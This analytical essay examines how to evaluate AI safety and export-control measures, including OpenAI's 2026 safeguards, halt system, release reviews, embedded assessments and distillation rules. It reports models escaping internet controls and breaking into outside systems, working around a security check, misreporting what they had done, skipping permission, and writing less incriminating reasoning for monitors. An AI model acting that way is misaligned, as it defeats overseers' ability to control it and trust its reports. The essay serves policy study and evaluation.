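OpenAI introduced so many safety measures in the second half of 2026 that they form a package of their own. Most of the details below about its training safeguards come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

- July: An internal research model got past the controls separating it from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
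- 7 August: OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.
- 18 August: OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.
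- 3 September: It released GPT-6 Astra.
- 20 September: A model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.
- 28 September: News broke that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On the same day the company published OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable.
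- 9 November: It announced a central system for halting models.
- 16 November: It announced agreements with four outside evaluators.
- Mid-November: It released GPT-6.2 Astra. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model second overall on 17 November.
- 18 November: It published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how the safeguards fit together, including limits on internet access and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

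OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because of its results in alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, *Wall Street Journal*) reported that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

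If GPT-6.2 is more honest than GPT-6.1 and more careful about permission, that does not show that every measure on the November list contributed, because the measures act at different points.

| Measure | What it changes first | Record that would show its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet access | Whether a model in training can reach outside systems | Escapes per 1,000 attempts by the same testers, before and after |
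| Halt system | Time between a decision to stop a model and the stop | Times of the alarm, the human check, the decision and the stop |
| Safety cases | Which training runs start or continue, and on what conditions | Drafts, objections and the changes they led to |
| Release reviews | Which models reach users | Test results for every candidate, including rejected ones |
| Changes in training | How the model behaves | The same tests on versions trained with and without the change |

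Only changes in training act directly on the model's behaviour. Limits on internet access and a halt system reduce the damage a badly behaved model can do. They could also improve later models indirectly. For instance, a model trained without live internet access might get less practice at taking unauthorised shortcuts, but evaluators would need to compare training environments to establish that.

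A release review can make released models look better without improving any model. Suppose a company develops four models with 2, 4, 6 and 8 serious faults per 1,000 tasks. The released models average 5 faults if the company releases all four and 3 if it rejects those with more than 5, even though it builds the models the same way in both cases. An evaluator can detect this only if the record includes the rejected models.

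Shelving GPT-6.1 had a more direct effect, because users continued with its predecessor for several weeks. The benefit is the difference in harm between those two models, multiplied by the amount of work users gave them. GPT-6.2's quality doesn't affect that benefit. The tests and the power to stop a release also depended on each other here. The tests would not have kept GPT-6.1 from users if nobody had acted on them, and without the tests OpenAI might not have known there was a reason to stop the release.

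In *Control Room*, OpenAI promises that its halt system will stop an agent within 35 seconds, counted from when someone decides to intervene. It would be misleading to compare this figure with the total time taken in the September incident, which Stan (2026) describes in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. In that incident, monitoring detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, as 日本時事新聞 reports. If the staff spent most of the remaining time working out what had happened, a faster switch would have saved very little of it. A drill that recorded all four times in the table would show how much time a faster switch could save.

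### Comparing one model with the next

A comparison of two model versions measures the combined effect of everything that changed between them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI attributes the better alignment to improvements ranging from the choice of training data to the grading of the model's work. The simulation can't show how much each improvement contributed.

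Weaker detection may also explain part of the halving. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, which monitors read to detect misbehaviour. If monitors caught 80 percent of Sol's misbehaviour and 60 percent of Astra's, a fall in flags from 100 to 50 would mean that actual misbehaviour fell from 125 cases to about 83, a reduction of a third instead of a half. OpenAI notes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so the loss of detection in ordinary work may be much smaller.

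Replaying old incidents gives clearer evidence about a single safeguard. In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it worked around a security check. The company added safeguards, including a monitor that can interrupt the model, then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and that its staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be low in severity.

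The model and the tasks stayed the same, so this comes much closer to measuring the added effect of the new safeguards than a comparison of two models would. But OpenAI chose the situations because something had gone wrong in them, and it had designed the safeguards with such incidents in mind. A fairer test would use incidents that the designers hadn't seen, run each one several times with the old and the new safeguards, and include ordinary tasks to count false alarms.

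The same approach could help with GPT-6.2. OpenAI could take a saved version from partway through training, continue training it with and without one change, and give both resulting versions the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. This is expensive for a large model and would cost less for a smaller one, but a change that makes a small model more honest may not do the same for a large one.

It is harder to tell whether either law contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1. Neither law sets a pass mark for honesty or for asking permission, and OpenAI had its own release policy before the legal duties began. The minutes of the decision would be the best evidence. If staff proposed releasing the model with a warning and the lawyers objected that this would break the published framework, SB 53 had an added effect. If nobody mentioned the law, it probably had little added effect.

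### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can't inspect minutes or rejected models unless a company gives them access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that will work with internal access. They will examine the models' alignment and safeguards, and the systems that monitor the models. The arrangement includes an on-site workspace, discussions with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest.

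A GovAI paper related to the group's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* argues that embedded assessments suit risks that depend on internal systems and practices. Ordinary customers might not be free to test AI products at all. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school whose draft contract for an AI product prohibited any "test or review" of it. The supplier removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations.

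Embedded evaluators also make it possible to estimate how many faults nobody has found. Suppose the company's own testers find 40 faults and the embedded evaluators, working separately, find 30, with 20 faults on both lists. The evaluators found half of the company's 40, which suggests that they find about half of all faults. Their 30 faults therefore imply a total of about 60. Together the two teams found 50, so about 10 remain undiscovered.

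The calculation assumes that faults found by one team are no more likely than other faults to be found by the second team. But both teams will usually find the obvious faults, which makes the estimated total too low. The assumption also fails if the company shows the outsiders its own list before they search. An evaluator should therefore ask that the two teams search separately, at least for a sample of models.

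The example also gives the added effect of the outsiders' search, which is the 10 faults that only they found, minus any that the company would have found before release anyway. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, on top of companies' own tests and independent assessment. If a government adopts that proposal, its testing will add only the faults that its testers find and that companies and independent assessors both miss, so a count of all the faults its testers find would exaggerate the effect.

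OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and request delays in publication. It also agrees the scope of each assessment with the assessors. Both conditions could hide the cases an evaluator most needs to see, such as a rejected model or an overruled objection. Choosing some of the training runs to examine at random, as proposed for chip inspections, would reduce the risk that the company steers assessors towards its best work.

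Unless the assessors had already started work, they are too new to explain much about GPT-6.2, which users had by the day after the announcement. Their published reports may be more useful for the next model. Even then, employees may behave differently because outsiders are present, so the assessors will be one of the measures under evaluation as well as a source of evidence about the others.

### The dispute over distillation

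Access rules apply to customers rather than to developers' internal practices. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. Neither company offers its models in mainland China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies elsewhere with majority owners in China. Providers also check customers' identities and vet applicants for some of their most capable products. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI searches for signs of distillation across groups of accounts and limits advanced cyber-defence and life-science tools to users who pass a review.

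American officials regard distillation as a serious loss. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026) that, according to an unnamed US official, Washington sees the practice as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

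All of these sources have an interest in the answer. A large role for distillation strengthens the case for American restrictions, while a small one reflects better on Chinese engineers. But even if they agreed on every fact, they could still disagree about the "main reason". As an invented example, suppose Chinese models were once 12 months behind and are now 5 months behind.

| What is missing | Gap in months | Narrowing lost, out of 7 months |
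|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Distillation | 9 | 4 |
| Better training methods | 10 | 5 |
| Chips obtained despite the controls | 9 | 4 |

Without distillation, the gap would have narrowed by less than half as much, so an official could reasonably call distillation the main reason it narrowed. By the same test, better training methods matter even more. The reductions in narrowing from removing each factor separately add up to 13 months, although the gap narrowed by only 7, because the factors depend on one another. A developer needs chips to train on another model's outputs, and good methods to make the most of them.

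A government deciding whether to tighten restrictions on distillation needs to know the added effect of a successful restriction (4 months in the table), which a ranking of causes doesn't provide.

Chip rules and access rules both affect the gap, so its size alone doesn't show which works better. If the gap grows from 5 to 8 months in 2027, the cause could be scarcer chips, better defences against distillation, faster American progress, or some combination. Measuring intermediate outcomes may help separate these effects.

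| | Less distillation | Fewer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of new models | Falls most in skills that a model can learn from another's answers | Falls more generally |
| Number of users a company can serve | Little direct change | Falls |
| Companies most affected | Those that relied on American models' outputs | Those that relied on imported or rented chips |

These patterns can overlap. A developer that can no longer distil may spend more computing power on training and have less for its users, which would look like a chip shortage. Both measures could also affect the same company. Moonshot is among those the US agencies accused, and it expects to suffer if it loses the chips it rents abroad. A developer that has plenty of domestic chips but relies heavily on the outputs of American models would be a more informative case.

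An American provider could gather better evidence by introducing a new defence on one model before the others. If Chinese models then stopped catching up, mainly in the skills where the protected model was strongest, distillation would be a likely explanation for their earlier progress. The provider would also have to check whether the suspected accounts had moved to its unprotected models.

### When users switch to another model

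Users defeat access rules mainly by moving to another source. The effect of blocking a model is therefore the difference between what a user could do with it and what they can still do with the best remaining alternative. The following invented figures show the damage a group of attackers causes each month, where 100 is the damage with every model available. "Hosted models" are those that users reach through a company's service, including through resold accounts.

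| | Open-weight models available | Open-weight models unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted models available | 100 | 100 |
| Hosted models blocked | 85 | 20 |

Blocking hosted models reduces damage from 100 to 85, because the attackers switch to slightly weaker open-weight models, which anyone can download. Removing open-weight models alone does not reduce damage. Doing both reduces damage by 80, so the interaction is −80 − (−15 − 0) = −65. If 40 percent of the attackers can still buy resold accounts after a block on hosted models, average damage is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 85 = 91, so the block reduces damage by only 9.

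On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It said attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

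This is good evidence that substitutes exist. It doesn't show how much damage access rules prevent, since the NCSC didn't estimate what the attackers would have done with unrestricted access to the strongest hosted models. The rise in attacks doesn't prove that the rules failed either, because open models and automated tools have been improving, and attacks might have risen further without the restrictions.

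The bottom-right cell of the table is also unattainable for models that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall every copy. An access rule on a new hosted model therefore mostly gives defenders time until an open model can do the same work. If open models are six months behind, defenders get about six months to repair the weaknesses that the hosted model could exploit. Many leading open models come from Chinese developers, so successful limits on distillation could lengthen that period and make customer checks more valuable. An evaluation of customer checks should therefore record how far behind the open models were at the time.

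Counts of banned accounts don't measure how many attackers a provider has stopped, because one attacker can lose ten accounts and open an eleventh. Comparing a provider that introduces strict checks with one that doesn't would count each attacker who switches providers twice, once as a decrease at the first and once as an increase at the second. The same problem arises with inventors who may have changed firms after the 2007 China Rule. Microsoft proposes expanding customer checks across the industry, which would prevent some of this switching, but not switching to open models.

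Evaluators need to follow users instead of accounts. Investigators can sometimes link attacks to the same group through its tools and methods, and could record which models it used before and after a ban. Evaluators could also track the price of resold accounts. If checks make accounts scarcer, this price should rise relative to the provider's normal rates, as the price of smuggled chips did in China. If it stays low after a new round of checks, that would suggest that buyers can still get accounts easily, or that they no longer need them because an open model is good enough. Sales volumes could help distinguish these explanations, since resellers would lose their customers only in the second case.

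## What can be decided when the parts cannot be separated

A government may have to decide whether to keep a measure whose effect nobody can isolate, but it doesn't always need an exact estimate. If a rule costs 20 and its benefit is worth between 50 and 60, the government should keep it, because even the lowest estimate of the benefit exceeds the cost.

### Bounds

Economists call the ends of such a range bounds. In the invented example, suppose an evaluator has seen only the 100 units of computing power with neither rule and the 40 with both. Let x be the outcome with only the chip rule and z the outcome with only the remote-access rule. Every effect then depends on one or both of these missing numbers:

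- The standalone effects are x − 100 for the chip rule and z − 100 for the remote-access rule.
- The added effects are 40 − z for the chip rule and 40 − x for the remote-access rule.
- The interaction is 140 − x − z.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes the usual procedure, in which the evaluator starts with what the data alone imply, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how each changes the range. Here the data alone imply very little. Computing power can't be negative, but x and z could otherwise be anything.

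Assume that no measure raises computing power, whatever other measures are in force. Then x is at most 100, because a higher value would mean that the chip rule raised computing power. It is at least 40, because a lower value would mean that adding the remote-access rule raised it. The same limits apply to z, so the effect of each rule on its own lies between −60 and 0.

Next, suppose outside evidence, such as engineers' estimates of how many chips the country could make for itself or rent abroad, puts x between 60 and 80. The chip rule's standalone effect and the remote-access rule's added effect are then both between −40 and −20. The other two effects depend on z, so their ranges stay as wide as before. Even if we knew exactly what the chip rule did by itself, the effect of repealing it today could still be anywhere between 0 and +60.

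The evaluator needs evidence about z to narrow that range. Suppose records show that the country rented at most 10 units abroad before either rule existed. If a remote-access rule alone can remove only rented computing power, z is between 90 and 100, and repealing the chip rule would add 50 to 60 units. Each row of the table also uses the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Chip rule, standalone | Remote-access rule, standalone | Chip rule, added | Remote-access rule, added | Interaction |
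|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure raises computing power | −60 to 0 | −60 to 0 | −60 to 0 | −60 to 0 | −60 to +60 |
| x is between 60 and 80 | −40 to −20 | −60 to 0 | −60 to 0 | −40 to −20 | −40 to +40 |
| The country rented at most 10 units | −40 to −20 | −10 to 0 | −60 to −50 | −40 to −20 | −40 to −10 |

In the last row the interaction must be negative, so the evaluator knows that the rules reinforce each other despite never having seen one of them in force alone.

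Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges, but people have less reason to believe those ranges. Manski (2026) calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. Weak assumptions are easier to share among people who disagree about much else, so a supporter and an opponent of chip controls might both accept the first row.

Even the first assumption can fail. A chip rule could lead a country to build so many factories that it ended up with 110 units. If adding a remote-access rule then cut the total to 40, its effect would be −70, which is outside the range in the table. The assumption is more likely to hold for the year after a ban than for the decade after it. It would be a poor assumption for the number of incident reports, because a testing duty should raise that number.

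The 100 and the 40 may also be uncertain. Nobody has observed how much computing power China would have today without controls. If the no-rules figure could be anywhere from 90 to 110, the package effect is between −70 and −50, and the first row's range for each standalone effect widens to −70 to 0.

The same method applies to missing records. Suppose BIS asks data centres whether they rent to Chinese companies, 80 percent reply, and a quarter of those say yes. If the replies are honest, the share of all data centres with Chinese customers is between 20 percent, if none of those that didn't reply have them, and 40 percent, if all of them do. Analysts often assume that those that don't reply resemble those that do, which would give 25 percent. Manski thinks this kind of assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment, and data centres with Chinese customers have an obvious reason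 not to answer.

### Sharing the credit

Officials and journalists often want one number for each measure, with the numbers adding up to the total. The Shapley value provides this. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's gains among its members. It considers every order in which a government could have adopted the components, records how much each component changes the outcome when it arrives, and averages the results. For n components there are n! orders, and the value for component i is

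(1/n!) × Σ [Y(earlier components and i) − Y(earlier components)], summed over all orders.

For the two rules, this gives the averaged shares from the original example: −42.5 for the chip rule (the average of −30 and −55) and −17.5 for the remote-access rule. Each share is the rule's standalone effect plus half of the interaction.

Calculating these values requires all four cells of the table. An evaluator who has seen only the 100 and the 40, and assumes that no measure raises computing power, can say only that the chip rule's value is between −60 and 0. The three assumptions together narrow it to between −50 and −35. For a package of five components, the calculation needs 32 outcomes, and joint adoption provides only two of them. An analyst could decide that an equal split of the −60 is fair, but that would not be an estimate of each measure's value.

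A statistical model can fill the blank cells only under strict conditions. Jeunen, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disentangling Causal Effects from Sets of Interventions* that non-experimental records and trials that set all the measures at once generally can't reveal what setting one measure would do, even with unlimited data. Two measures may occur together because one leads to the other or because something else leads to both, and the data can fit either explanation.

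Jeunen and colleagues also found conditions under which such data are enough. Among other things, no measure may cause another, and random influences must simply add to the outcome and follow a bell curve. If one measure leads to another, the analyst can recover the effect of the later measure but not the earlier one. BIS adopted the remote-access rule to close a gap in the chip rules, so the analyst could not recover the effect of the chip rules. The conditions also suit measures that vary by degree, such as drug doses, better than rules that are either in force or not.

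Even with all the cells filled in, the Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of a decision. The chip rule's Shapley value is 42.5 units, but repealing the rule would add 55.

The Shapley value also depends on how the government divides its rules into documents. Suppose the remote-access rule comes as two texts, one with the duty and one with the penalties, and neither works without the other. There are now three components and six orders. The chip rule changes computing power by −30 in four of them and by −55 in the two where it comes last, so its value is −38.3 instead of −42.5, and the two remote-access texts share −21.7, even though the rules and their effects are the same as before. The Shapley value may still be a reasonable way to divide a joint budget between agencies, as long as they agree on the list of components first.

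### Judging the package whole

An evaluator who can't separate the effects of the parts can treat the package as one measure. Matthay and colleagues suggest that this may be the most useful approach when governments always adopt certain policies as a set. It is clearly right when no part works alone. If the chip rule and the other rule each do nothing by themselves but together remove 60 units, there is no meaningful way to divide the 60 between them.

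Policies that complement each other are also the hardest to observe separately. Matthay and colleagues found that policies that could serve as alternatives were found together less often; countries with child tax credits, for example, tended not to have child tax allowances. The data may therefore be better for alternatives, where separate estimates matter most because a government choosing between them needs to know how well each works.

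The objection is that governments pay for, repeal and copy measures one at a time. Suppose each unit of computing power removed is worth 1 to the government, the chip rule costs 20 and the remote-access rule costs 10. The package removes 60 units, so its net value is 60 − 30 = 30. The table gives the net value of three choices under four of the possibilities that fit the figures of 100 and 40.

| What the rules do | Keep both | Keep only the chip rule | Keep only the remote-access rule |
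|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 30 | 10 | −5 |
| The chip rule does all the work | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Either rule is enough by itself | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Neither rule works without the other | 30 | −20 | −10 |

Someone evaluating the package would find a net value of 30 in every row and could fairly call it a success. But in the second row the government wastes 10 a year on the remote-access rule, and in the third it wastes 20 on the chip rule.

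A country that copies only part of a package faces the same problem. If it adopts the EU's testing duties without giving a regulator the power to impose fines, evaluations of the whole EU package do not measure the effect of what it adopted.

A reasonable compromise is to group the parts that depend on each other and evaluate each group. Tests of a model and the power to stop its release belong in one group, as the shelving of GPT-6.1 illustrates, while a duty to publish a summary of training data can be evaluated on its own. The evaluator can then focus on the group a government is thinking of changing.

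### The burden of proof

When there is no evidence on whether a component works, the side that has the burden of proof loses. The component never becomes law if its supporters must first prove that it works, and it stays in force if its opponents must prove that it doesn't.

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors called for "evidence-based" AI policy. They argued that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments make heavy commitments. They also wanted more research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, likewise appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 that year.

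Bommasani's group has since placed more emphasis on producing evidence. It describes a dilemma: acting early may produce useless rules, but waiting may leave society exposed. It recommends that governments encourage testing before release, monitor harms after release, protect outside researchers and require companies to disclose more about their safety practices.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), a reply to the 2024 article, argues that the existing evidence systematically leaves out some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than others. A good record can mislead too, as the space shuttle Challenger's did when it exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches.

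If governments wait for strong evidence before they require disclosure, they may never get that evidence. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel interests called for more research as a way to delay regulation. Bommasani's group also acknowledges this history.

Casper and colleagues' solution depends on the kind of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. They consider it a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce some of the missing knowledge. They list 15 process measures. By their count, the EU was the only one of seven jurisdictions that had enacted a duty to report incidents by February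 2025. California has since enacted one.

Critics object that these duties would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of what the duties require. This also weakens their case a little, since duties that overlap with existing promises would change less. Critics also fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers.

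Both groups now want more testing and disclosure, so they agree more than the tone of their dispute suggests. They differ mainly over how much evidence a government needs before it restricts developers. Both focus on evidence that a risk exists. But someone judging one component of a package often has a different problem, because the risk may be beyond doubt while no one knows how much the component reduces it.

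### Cost, reversibility and learning

Suppose the evaluator knows only that the chip rule's added effect is between −60 and 0, so the rule is worth between 0 and 60, and that it costs 20. A government that insists on ruling out an effect of zero before keeping the rule would repeal it, and might lose a benefit worth 60 to save 20. Manski criticises medical researchers for relying on tests of this kind. These tests conventionally allow a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a new treatment differs from the old one, but a 10 to 20 percent chance of missing a real difference. They also ignore how much harm each mistake would do.

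Manski favours minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Keeping the chip rule wastes 20 if the rule does nothing, while repealing it forgoes a net gain of 40 if the rule is worth 60, so the rule should be kept under this criterion. In general, if a rule is worth between L and U and its cost lies in that range, the criterion supports keeping it when the cost is below the midpoint, (L + U)/2, which is 30 here.

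The criterion depends only on the extremes, so a government with good reason to think the effect is close to zero should give that some weight. It should also compare the rule with other ways of reaching the same goal, as Baldwin argued governments should do with sanctions.

A measure that looks unpromising can still be worth trying if the government will learn from it. Suppose a new duty costs 6 a year and is equally likely to be worth 10 a year or nothing. On average it loses 1 a year, or 5 over five years. But if the first year reveals whether the duty works, the government can drop it when it doesn't. The first year still loses 1 on average, but each of the next four has an even chance of gaining 4 and so gains 2 on average. The whole plan is therefore worth 7.

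This works only if the government can learn the duty's effect in the first year and would drop the duty if it failed, which an expiry date makes more likely. If the duty starts on the same day and at the same firms as four others, the government may learn nothing about its separate effect. The expected gain of 7 then disappears, and the best choice is not to adopt the duty at all, even though it would have been worth trying alone.

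An incident-reporting duty needs little proof that it works before it is adopted, because it costs a large developer little, a legislature can repeal it, and its records help evaluators judge other measures. Other process requirements don't necessarily have these advantages. A requirement for lengthy outside assessments, for example, could cost far more than a narrow ban.

A ban on chip sales needs more evidence because exporters lose revenue, and repealing the ban may not undo the investment in Chinese factories that it encouraged. But failing to act can be irreversible too, because nobody can recall chips already sold or model weights already published. A short delay for testing before a developer publishes a model's weights can therefore be sensible even before anyone has proved that the tests catch dangerous faults, since the government can end the delay at any time.

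### Reading a claim that a measure worked

Suppose a 2027 headline says the remote-access rule worked, on the grounds that Chinese developers released fewer models than the year before. A reader can check the claim in three steps.

1. **Which effect does it mean?** Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, defines an effect as a contrast between the outcomes of two actions. Smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, and prevent it compared with smoking two packs. The headline could be comparing the present with a world without any chip controls, or with one that has every control except the remote-access rule. Both alternatives should be things that somebody could actually do. "Ending distillation", for instance, is a result, and its consequences would depend on whether providers achieved it with technical defences or by refusing customers.
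2. **What else changed?** The same document imposed licence requirements on chips for five more countries, and American companies were improving their defences against distillation. Developers may also have released fewer models because they were training larger ones.
3. **Which comparison isolates the rule?** One candidate is to compare developers that rented most of their chips abroad with similar developers that had theirs in China, before and after November 2026. The two groups should have faced the same defences against distillation and relied on American models to a similar extent. If no such comparison exists, the headline is at best a claim about the whole package, and the reader should ask what range of effects the remote-access rule could have had within it.
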